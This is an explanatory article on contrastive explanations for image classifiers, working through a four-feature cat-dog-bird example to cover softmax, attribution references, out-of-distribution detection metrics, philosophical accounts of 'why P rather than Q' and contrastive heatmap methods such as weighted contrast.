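# Explaining why a classifier rejects a class: contrastive explanations and out-of-distribution inputs

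## What does it mean for a classifier to reject a class?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "bird" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. When it chooses one class, it rejects all the others. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make such outputs understandable to people, can explain why "cat" got a high score or why the classifier chose "cat" rather than "dog". The second explanation is contrastive. A related field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, deals with inputs that fit no class on the list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

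"Reject" has two meanings here. In class rejection, the classifier ranks a class below another class. In input rejection, the classifier, or a detector attached to it, declines to assign the input to any class. A standard classifier performs class rejection on every input, but input rejection requires an additional mechanism because the classifier's arithmetic always selects a class.

### From picture to probabilities

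A neural network that classifies images first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present. For each class, it then multiplies the features by that class's weights, sums the results and adds a constant to get a raw score called the logit. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, write this step as a single matrix product, which takes in 512 features in the version of ResNet-18, a common image network, that they trained. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

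Most of the 512 features in a real network have no obvious name, so a made-up classifier with four named features is easier to follow. Its constants are zero and its weights are these:

| Class | Fur | Whiskers | Long snout | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bird | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A positive weight counts towards a class and a negative weight counts against it. For example, a photo of a cat might have feature values of 1 for fur, 1 for whiskers, 0 for a long snout and 1 for eyes. The cat logit is then 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 7, the dog logit is 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5, and the bird logit is −2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 0.

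Users usually see probabilities rather than logits, and the function that converts one into the other is the softmax. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, class k gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. For the cat photo, the three exponentials are about 1,096.6, 148.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.880 for cat, 0.119 for dog and 0.001 for bird. The largest probability, 0.880, is the classifier's confidence.

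The denominator sums over only the listed classes, so the probabilities of cat, dog and bird add up to 1 even when the photo shows none of them. We can read 0.880 as the chance that the photo shows a cat only if we already know that it shows a cat, a dog or a bird. Even then, the classifier may be over- or underconfident.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential also magnifies small gaps between logits. A lead of 2 makes cat about 7.4 times as probable as dog. The probabilities depend only on these gaps. If the same cat shuts its eyes, the logits drop to 5, 3 and −2, because eyes carry a weight of 2 for every class, and the probabilities don't change. Evidence that raises or lowers every logit by the same amount has no effect on the softmax probabilities, even though it may be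 the evidence that helps show whether the picture contains an animal at all.

### Outranked, ambiguous or unknown

The classifier rejects dog for the cat photo because cat scores higher, even though the photo contains plenty of evidence for dog. Cat has seven points and dog has five. The classifier rejects bird for a different reason. The fur counts against bird and cancels what the eyes contribute. For an input like this, an explanation has to identify what the photo contained, or lacked, that put cat above dog.

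If the lower half of the animal's face is hidden, the feature values become 1, 0, 0 and 1. Cat and dog then both get a logit of 5 and a probability of about 0.498. The program still prints one label, chosen by its tie-breaking rule. If it prints "cat", the photo cannot explain why the label was not "dog", because it does not favour cat over dog. It is more useful to ask which missing evidence would have decided between them.

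A rabbit is a harder case. It has fur, whiskers and eyes and no long snout, so its four feature values match the cat's, and the classifier gives it the same 0.880 for cat. "Why cat rather than dog?" has a correct answer, the whiskers, but that answer is useless because it doesn't address whether the input supports any label on the list. Unknown inputs also don't share a pattern that would identify them. A photo of a brick wall has zero for every feature, so it gets a third for each class and looks like an extreme case of ambiguity.

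Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are different, though a classifier can be unsure in both cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, and the networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet pictures, although all of them came from the distribution that the networks had trained on. When they used uncertainty to tell such pictures from pictures of classes outside ImageNet, it correctly ranked a random pair, one of each kind, only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They argue that uncertainty about which label applies is different from uncertainty about whether any label applies. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes an airplane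 from both, and may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog.

### Attribution in a linear model

An attribution is a number for each input feature that gives its contribution to an output. In a linear model, such as the four-feature classifier, the contribution is simply the weight times the feature value:

| Class | Fur | Whiskers | Long snout | Eyes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
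| Dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Bird | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A feature's contribution to a logit (its weight times its value) differs from the weight alone, which measures how sensitive the logit is to a change in the feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of future capital in which one investment has a weight of 1.05 and another a weight of 10. An extra unit of money adds far more to future capital in the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000.

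The zeros in the long-snout column can mislead. A long snout would have raised dog to 7 and lowered cat to 6, so its absence affected the outcome, yet it receives no attribution for any class. This happens because multiplying by the feature value implicitly compares the photo with an input of all zeros. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that values close to the reference get little attribution. If the reference instead has every feature at 0.5, the missing snout contributes +0.5 to cat and −1 to dog. Both references satisfy completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the reference. Cat's attributions sum to 7 − 0 with the zero reference and to 7 − 3 with the other. Completeness therefore doesn't determine which reference to use.

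Deep networks are not linear, so the exactness is lost too. A common substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as a feature changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that, for smooth models, any attribution method that meets three conditions gives the gradient times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. The conditions are completeness, linearity (the attributions for a sum of two models add up), and zero attribution for features that never affect the output. Their bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of the model and is zero for a linear one. They also note that existing methods give inconsistent attributions for the same network and input, and that researchers have not agreed which is correct.

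For images, software usually displays attributions as a heatmap, a coloured overlay with one value per pixel or region. The meaning of the colours varies. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual scheme as red for pixels that support the chosen class and blue for pixels that suppress it. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) uses a scale from 0 to 1 on which blue marks the lowest relevance, so blue does not necessarily mark evidence against a class. The early saliency maps of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) rank pixels by the size of the gradient and drop its sign, so they cannot distinguish support from opposition.

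Every heatmap also belongs to one class, which according to Ancona and colleagues is usually the correct one for the picture. For the cat photo, the cat map would show fur, whiskers and eyes in red, and the dog map would show the fur and eyes just as strongly. Someone who looks only at the cat map will probably take the fur as a reason for "cat" over "dog", although it supports both equally.

### New classes and new conditions

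Most classifiers rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. An input can violate this assumption by belonging to a new class (semantic shift) or by looking different, because of noise or another camera for example, while its correct label stays the same (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system not trained on bicycles, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift.

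In the four-feature example, a dim photo might halve the cat's whisker value. The logits become 6, 5 and 0, and confidence in cat falls from 0.880 to about 0.730, though the label is still right. Confidence for the rabbit in good light is still 0.880, so a detector that rejected low-confidence inputs would reject the cat before the rabbit.

Whether a system should reject the dim cat depends partly on the system's purpose, and researchers use the terms inconsistently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, count covariate-shifted pictures as in-distribution because a blurry dog is still a dog. *DisCoPatch* (2025) calls corrupted ImageNet pictures "Covariate Shift OOD" and treats them as something to detect. Flagging a blurry dog is therefore an error under the first definition but correct under the second. Yang and colleagues take new classes to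 be the mainstream meaning of OOD, but they allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. The mainstream meaning is the relevant one when the question is whether any class fits.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near and far. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count small photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. Whether an input is near or far depends on the training data. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST set, which share a background style with handwritten digits, are near-OOD for a digit classifier but far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The rabbit is near-OOD for the cat-dog-bird classifier,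 and a page of print would be far-OOD.

### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a score, accepts inputs that score above a threshold as normal and rejects the rest. Suppose the score is the classifier's confidence. Of 20 photos of cats, dogs and birds, ten score 0.99, nine score 0.70 and one scores 0.40. Five photos of other things score 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD one. Pairing each of the 20 normal photos with each of the 5 OOD photos gives 100 pairs. The OOD photos at 0.90 and 0.80 each score below ten normal photos, those at 0.65 and 0.50 each score below nineteen, and the one at 0.30 scores below all twenty. The normal photo therefore scores higher in 78 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is the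 result of guessing and 1 is perfect.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the normal photos. To accept 19 of the 20 normal photos here, the detector must accept every photo that scores 0.70 or more. Two of the five OOD photos also score that high, so FPR@95 is 40% (lower is better).

The two figures can give very different impressions of the same detector. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested plain confidence as a detector on a CIFAR-10 network, with crops from another photo collection as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, but at the 95% setting the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD pictures.

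Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". *OpenOOD* (2022) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, as Liang and colleagues do, while its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, treats OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the two leaves AUROC unchanged. The swap does change FPR@95. With OOD inputs as positive, FPR@95, read literally, is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, catching all five OOD photos requires flagging every photo at 0.90 or below. That includes half of the normal photos, so FPR@95 becomes 50% instead of 40%.

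These measures can be used to check whether near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far ones. When Zhang and colleagues used only the classifier's confidence to detect OOD inputs, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 88.0% on near inputs and 90.7% on far ones. The gap was wider on ImageNet, at 76.0% against 85.2%. But ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes made it hard to rank the test sets by meaning, so the researchers grouped them by how difficult they were for detectors, which accounts for some of that gap. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, far inputs were harder to detect, at 77.8% against 80.3% for near ones. This is possible because a classifier can give a confident label to an input that looks nothing like its training pictures.

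## Does a good explanation have to say why the answer was not something else?

Fur, whiskers and eyes all raised the cat score in the example photo, but only the whiskers put cat above dog. Whether an explanation should give the full list or only the whiskers depends on what counts as an answer to a "why" question, which philosophers of science have debated for decades. A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what did not. Some philosophers think every why-question has a foil, even if it is unstated. Others think answering a contrastive question takes nothing more than an ordinary explanation of what happened and what didn't.

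### The parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) splits a why-question into three parts. The topic is the statement that needs explaining. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as an answer. For the cat photo, the topic is that the classifier chose "cat", and the contrast class might be cat, dog and bird. "Why cat?" can express several questions because these parts can vary. For example, the answer is about whiskers if the relevance relation covers features of the photo, but it may be about the pictures in the training set if the relation covers the classifier's history.

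On this account a why-question also presupposes that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that at least one relevant answer exists. If a presupposition fails, the question needs correcting rather than answering. Someone who asks why the classifier labelled this photo "dog" should hear that it didn't. (A photo of something that is not on the list at all causes a related problem, because the question may assume that one of the classes fits.)

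According to van Fraassen, a good answer favours the topic over its rivals, but it doesn't have to make the topic probable in absolute terms. The whiskers easily meet this standard, since the classifier scores cat and dog equally when the whiskers are hidden.

The weak point in van Fraassen's account is the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he puts no limit on it, so any true statement can answer any why-question if the relation is chosen to suit. The objection also applies to software, where any heatmap counts as an explanation if its designer may decide what "relevant" means.

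### A cause that makes the difference

Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. This limits what can count as an explanation, but it still leaves too many candidates, because every event has a great many causes. In a later essay, *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer there may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both are right about the causes, but they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

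In the best-known example from *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton went to see *Jumpers*, a modern play, rather than *Candide*. His liking for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If this is right, a cause can explain a contrast without explaining the fact alone. An explanation of a fact can also fail to explain a contrast. Explaining why the mercury rose in a thermometer will usually cover why it rose rather than fell, but Lipton points out that the explanation probably assumes that the mercury did not break the glass.

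His rule for such cases is the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose that Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, even though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

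The four-feature classifier behaves similarly. Fur supports cat and dog equally, so it can't explain why the classifier chose cat over dog, but it is the main reason the classifier chose cat over bird.

David Lewis proposed a different test, which Lipton rejects. For Lewis, an explanation of P rather than Q cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be near friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had friends in both places. If both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. The Difference Condition correctly rules it out, because it requires the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, to be absent.

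Lipton lists several gaps in the condition. It leaves unclear which events count as "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but this is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. It also leaves unclear how to explain an outcome when some differences favor it and others favor the alternative. This second problem is fairly easy for a linear classifier. If the cat has a slightly long snout, with a value of 0.5, its logits become 6.5 for cat and 6 for dog. An explanation can report that the whiskers add two points to cat's lead and the snout subtracts one and a half, leaving half a point. Nobody can measure Lewis's reasons for going to Australia this way, and deep networks, where features interact, fall somewhere in between.

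### Is the contrast just two ordinary explanations?

Dennis Temple, in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), and David-Hillel Ruben, in *Explaining Contrastive Facts* (1987), took the opposing view that "why P rather than Q?" asks only for an explanation of P and of not-Q. If so, contrastive questions need no special theory. When P and Q exclude each other, there is even less to explain, because whatever explains P also establishes that Q did not happen.

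Lipton calls this last version the exclusion model and has two objections to it. First, it cannot deal with foils that are compatible with the fact, since Smith's having paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. Second, it gives the same answer for every incompatible foil. Suppose a runner called Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does especially well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude. The exclusion model would treat both cases the same way, by explaining Johnson's win and adding that only one runner can win.

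The paresis case is a weak objection to the broader view, though, because someone who explains both halves can correctly say that Smith had syphilis and Jones did not. The theatre case is a harder test, because a full explanation of "he saw *Jumpers*" has to include why he went out. A defender of Temple can reply that the asker already knows he went out, and that the missing part of the explanation is his liking for modern plays. The foil then helps to choose which part to mention, without changing what there is to explain. This reply is reasonable and narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides would tell the asker about the liking for modern plays, but they disagree about whether reciting the entire causal history answers the question.

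A complete causal history is often a poor answer for practical purposes. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke, and a god who gives its owner a full deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes in that deduction also help the car run normally, so removing one may stop the engine altogether. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the faulty part.

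Each side is partly right about classifiers. A classifier's label is the result of a comparison between scores, so a complete explanation of the label already includes every contrast, as Temple and Ruben would expect. But an attribution for the cat logit explains only why cat scored seven, and cat would have lost if another class had scored eight. The common practice of showing a heatmap for the winning class's score treats an explanation of the score as an explanation of the label. This is the mistake in the exclusion model, and it remains a mistake even if contrasts are nothing special.

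A complete explanation would also be long. The last layer of a network with 512 features and 1,000 classes has 512,000 weights. Comparing two classes involves only 512 differences between weights, and most of them may be small. The foil adds no new fact about the network, but without it a reader has little idea which weights to examine.

### Which foils make sense

Not every foil yields a sensible question. Nobody could answer "Why did the classifier output 'cat' rather than the train being late?", even though the fact is true and the foil is false. In *Why P Rather Than Q?* (1994), Eric Barnes proposed that fact and foil must both be possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Two labels from one classifier meet this requirement because the same calculation could have produced either, but a label missing from the classifier's list does not. The only answer to "why 'cat' rather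 than 'rabbit'?" is then that the classifier has no rabbit class, which a heatmap of the photo cannot show.

Barnes's requirement rules out nonsensical questions but still allows many uninformative ones. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) took a photo that a network had labelled "bull-mastiff", a breed of dog, and made a heatmap for each of its 999 foils in ImageNet. For most foils, such as golf ball and minibus, the heatmap highlighted the dog's face, as did the ordinary heatmap for "bull-mastiff" without any foil. The contrast added much only when the foil was a similar class. With boxer, another breed, as the foil, the heatmap highlighted the snout. A demonstration on a single photo can't show how often distant foils give identical answers, but the reason similar foils are more informative is general. When two classes share most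 of their evidence, only a few features distinguish them.

The choice of foil can also change the answer without changing the subject. In another demonstration, Prabhushankar and colleagues used a network that rates picture quality from 0 to 1. It gave a distorted photo of a lighthouse 0.58. Their method marked distortion in the lighthouse to explain why the score was 0.58 rather than 0.75, and also marked the cliff and parts of the sky to explain why it was 0.58 rather than 1.

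Foils are particularly useful for choosing which absences to cite in an explanation. The cat photo has no long snout, but it also has no wings, wheels or saxophone. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock point out that people constantly explain events by things that did not happen, which raises the question of why only a few of the countless absences explain anything. The missing snout matters a good deal when the foil is dog and less when it is bird, while the missing saxophone is irrelevant to both.

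### From philosophy to AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this literature into AI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that researchers who built explainable systems had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He wanted them to use findings from this research, including that people's why-questions are contrastive, that people select a few causes instead of giving them all, and that explaining is a social exchange that depends on what the listener already believes.

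Surprise links these findings, because people tend to ask "why P?" when they expected something else, and that expectation is the foil. A person who asks why the classifier said "cat" probably had another animal in mind, and an explainer can tell from the foil what the person doesn't know. A contrastive answer should also be simpler to give and to follow, since it leaves out whatever the two outcomes share. These are reasons to expect contrastive explanations to help people, but only experiments with users can confirm that they do.

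Miller then made the idea more precise using structural models, in which equations describe how each variable depends on others. He separated two kinds of question that are easily confused when phrased with "rather than". In a counterfactual question, such as "Why did this photo get 'cat' rather than 'dog'?", the foil did not happen. In a bi-factual question, such as "Why did this photo get 'cat' when that one got 'dog'?", both outcomes happened. The answer to either kind pairs two sets of values for the same variables, one that produced the fact and one that produced, or would have produced, the foil.

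The two questions can have different answers. Suppose we compare the cat photo with a photo of a dog that has fur, eyes and a long snout but no visible whiskers. The classifier gives the dog photo a logit of 4 for cat and 7 for dog. Cat leads by two points in the first photo and trails by three in the second, a difference of five points. The whiskers account for two of these points and the snout for three. The snout therefore contributes more to the bi-factual answer, although an attribution for the cat photo alone, measured from zero, assigns the snout a score of zero.

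Lipton sees the two kinds of question as more closely related than this suggests. He argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we usually want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. We can't observe that, so we use Jones as a stand-in for the healthy Smith. Comparing Smith with Jones also makes the question more definite. Smith could have stayed well in many ways, but the comparison holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including things the questioner doesn't know about.

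The experiment that is impossible for Smith is easy with a classifier. Anyone with access to the classifier can edit the photo, run it again and compare the two results. This makes the stand-in less necessary, but still useful, because an edited photo may look like nothing a camera would produce and a real photo of a dog avoids that problem.

AI researchers have not settled on terms for these distinctions. In *REASONX*, a tool for explaining decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) use "contrastive explanation" for an input similar to the original that gets a different output. Many other researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. State and colleagues avoid "counterfactual" because it has a related but different meaning in statistical work on causes. Such an input shows what would have to be different to change the output. This is close to answering "why P rather than Q?",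 but it doesn't by itself show which features of the original favored P over Q.

### Who picks the foil

The easiest foil for an explanation tool to use is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, because the user doesn't have to specify it. The runner-up is often similar to the predicted class, so the contrast is likely to be informative. But the user may want a contrast with a different class. For the cat photo, the runner-up is dog, so a user who expected "bird" would be told about the whiskers but not about the fur, which contributed most to cat scoring higher than bird.

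The class that the user expected is the better foil on Miller's account, and the most useful one when the classifier has made a mistake, since the user then wants to know why it didn't choose the correct class. But the tool has to get this class from the user or guess it. Users may also have in mind a foil that isn't on the list of classes, or one that is finer than those classes. State and colleagues describe a small decision tree that labels a cup of water "liquid" if the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees, and "not liquid" otherwise. At 10 degrees, someone who expected ice needs only the lower limit and someone who expected steam needs only the upper one, but the tree labels both ice and steam "not liquid", so they count as the same foil. Their tool partly deals with such cases by letting users set their own conditions on the contrasting input.

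A third option is to contrast the answer with all the other classes at once, as van Fraassen's contrast class allows. This suits someone who didn't expect a particular class. But the classifier rejects different classes for different reasons, so a single explanation has to either list many contrasts or average them. With 999 foils, an average would mostly reflect the contrasts with classes like golf ball and minibus, and the boxer's snout would barely affect it.

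The foil can also be greater confidence in the same class. When Prabhushankar and colleagues set the foil equal to the predicted class, the heatmap marked what kept the network from being fully confident, which in the bull-mastiff photo was a cat sitting next to the dog. "Why not more certain?" is a sensible question for someone deciding whether to trust a label, and using the runner-up or the expected class as the foil would not answer it.

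### Does a score count as a reason against a class?

A doctor who rules out a broken wrist because the X-ray shows intact bone has a reason against that diagnosis, whatever the alternatives are. A standard classifier probably has no reasons of this kind. Fur's weight of −2 for bird may look like one, but it can be removed without changing the classifier's probabilities for any input. Adding 2 to the fur weight of all three classes does this, making the weights 5 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for bird. The labels and probabilities alone therefore cannot show whether fur counts against bird or merely fails to count for it.

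Fur gives cat a five-point advantage over bird under both sets of weights. So there are reasons why the softmax classifier favors one class over another, and these remain after a change that removes the apparent reason against bird. This is a stronger argument for contrastive explanation than any of the philosophers' cases, though it applies only to systems that compare scores. It also counts against ordinary attributions for a single logit, since fur's contribution to cat rises from three to five although nothing the user sees has changed. The weights of a trained network are still facts about that network, and the size of its logits may carry information that the softmax discards, but that information doesn't affect which class wins.

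Other classifiers can exclude a class outright. In the tree for the cup of water, a temperature above zero rules out ice, whatever else is true of the cup. In the four-feature classifier, however, enough of one feature can overcome any advantage from another.

### When "why cat?" is enough

Some questions need no explicit foil. A spam filter has two classes, so "why spam?" can only mean "why spam rather than not spam?" In a decision tree, the rule that an input followed, which State and colleagues call a factual explanation, determines the label whichever alternative the user has in mind. The rule can be longer than a particular user needs, as with the cup of water, but it is correct for all users. When the foil is as unlike a bull-mastiff as a golf ball is, the plain heatmap for "bull-mastiff" already shows what the contrastive one would.

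A foil can also hide relevant evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a photo supports "cat" at all needs to see the fur and the eyes, but an explanation of why it supports "cat" better than "dog" leaves them out because they support both classes equally.

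## Which parts of the input count against another class?

Heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" often look alike, so comparing them often doesn't show why a classifier chose one class over the other. Rudin (2018) gives an extreme example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One heatmap of a dog photo shows the evidence that it is a Siberian husky, and another shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same, so nobody could tell from them why the network would choose one label over the other.

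Rudin points out that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and a photo has the same edges whichever class the heatmap is for. She also criticises publishing heatmaps only for the correct class. Someone who sees only the husky heatmap will probably think it explains the label, although the heatmaps for all the other classes could be identical, even in a network that is always wrong.

Two heatmaps can also look alike because the classifier uses the same evidence for both classes. For the cat photo, accurate maps of the cat and dog logits would differ only in the whiskers. Subtracting one map from the other removes what they share. Subtraction doesn't help if the method merely traces edges, because both maps then show the same edges and their difference is mostly noise.

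### Early ways of subtracting a class

Most methods for contrasting classes work backwards from the network's output to the image. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced *excitation backpropagation*, which gives each neuron the probability that it "wins" a competition to account for the chosen class, and passes these probabilities down layer by layer through positive connections only. According to *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), the contrastive version cancels the neurons that win for both sides of the contrast and amplifies the rest.

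Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, did something similar with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class's score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Their method runs the procedure twice, once for the class and once for a "dual" concept that stands for its opposite. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) gives the final step as

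$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

where R is the relevance of a pixel. The maximum sets every negative difference to zero, so the map shows what favours a class but not what counts against it. If we use dog as the opposite of cat, the map for cat shows the whiskers. With the roles reversed, the map for dog is blank, and a user who wants to know what counted against dog has to look at the map for cat.

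*Grad-CAM*, probably the most common heatmap method in this literature, has a similar final step. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where a pattern occurs in the image. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) explains that Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class's logit over each grid, adds up the grids weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. Reversing the sign of the gradients would instead highlight the regions that lower the logit.

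A map made with reversed gradients still describes only one class's logit. Nothing in the cat photo lowers the dog logit, so a reversed map for dog would be blank. The classifier chose cat over dog because the whiskers raised the cat logit, and no map of the dog logit can show this.

Prabhushankar and colleagues treat the foil as the correct label, calculate the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and feed the gradient of that loss into Grad-CAM. When a network correctly recognised a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the body, and the contrast with flamingo highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. For a convertible contrasted with a coupé, the method highlighted the roof. These results make sense, but they are demonstrations on selected pictures, with no numerical test of whether the highlighted regions affected the network's choice.

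### Which foils to subtract

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways to handle a classifier with many foils. Let φ_t be a feature's attribution for the target class t, and φ_s its attribution for another class s. With c classes, the three contrasts are:

$$\text{mean: } \phi_t - \frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{s \neq t}\phi_s \qquad \text{max: } \phi_t - \phi_{s^*} \qquad \text{weighted: } \phi_t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\phi_s$$

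Mean contrast subtracts the average attribution over all the other classes. Max contrast subtracts only the attribution for s\*, the highest-scoring class other than the target. Weighted contrast, which is Wang and Wang's own proposal, subtracts an average in which each class counts according to its softmax probability after removing the target from the list:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

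For the cat photo, removing cat leaves dog with a logit of 5 and bird with 0, so dog has a weight of about 0.993 and bird about 0.007. The attributions for cat are then:

| Explanation of "cat" | Fur | Whiskers | Long snout | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean contrast | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Max contrast (with dog) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.03 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

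Mean contrast ranks fur first because it weights bird and dog equally, although bird is not a serious competitor. Max and weighted contrast nearly agree here because dog is the only serious competitor. All three assign zero to the eyes, which are shared evidence that the photo contains an animal.

The contrasts can also be computed for the classes the classifier did not choose. For dog, the weighted contrast assigns about −2 to the whiskers and almost nothing to the other features. For bird, it assigns −5 to the fur and about −1.8 to the whiskers. The whiskers therefore count against both dog and bird, even though their weight for each of those classes is zero.

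A contrastive explanation still depends on the choice of reference. In the table, the missing long snout contributes nothing to cat's lead over dog. With a reference of 0.5 for every feature, it contributes 1.5 points, while the whiskers contribute 1. The main reason the photo isn't classified as a dog is therefore different for each reference.

With only two classes, all three contrasts reduce to the difference between the two logits. Wang and Wang use this to argue that contrast is the normal case. A spam filter can produce a single score for "spam", or one score for each class followed by a softmax. A feature's weight explains the decision in the first design, but the second requires the difference between the feature's two weights, so explaining one logit alone would leave out half of the comparison.

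The choice of contrast matters much more when there are many classes. Wang and Wang made Grad-CAM maps for a network that distinguishes 200 kinds of bird. The mean contrast maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps, because each of the 199 foils had a tiny weight and many of them cancelled one another. The max contrast maps for the top two classes were exact negatives of each other and ignored the third class. In one photo, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast maps showed that the head supported the cowbird more, but the max contrast maps did not.

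### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

Weighted contrast may look like an arbitrary compromise between the other two, but it follows from the softmax. Raising a class's own logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it. The exact rates are

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1-p_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_s} = -p_t\,p_s \quad (s \neq t)$$

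By the chain rule, the gradient of p_t with respect to the input is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its rate:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\nabla z_t - p_t\sum_{s\neq t}p_s\nabla z_s$$

The other classes share a total probability of 1 − p_t, and class s holds a fraction α_s of it, so p_s = (1 − p_t)α_s. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla z_s\right)$$

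The expression in brackets is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. The factor in front, about 0.106 for the cat photo, is the same for every feature, so it changes the overall size of the attributions but not their proportions. A program can therefore get the weighted contrast from a single backward pass that starts at the probability, without making a separate map for each class.

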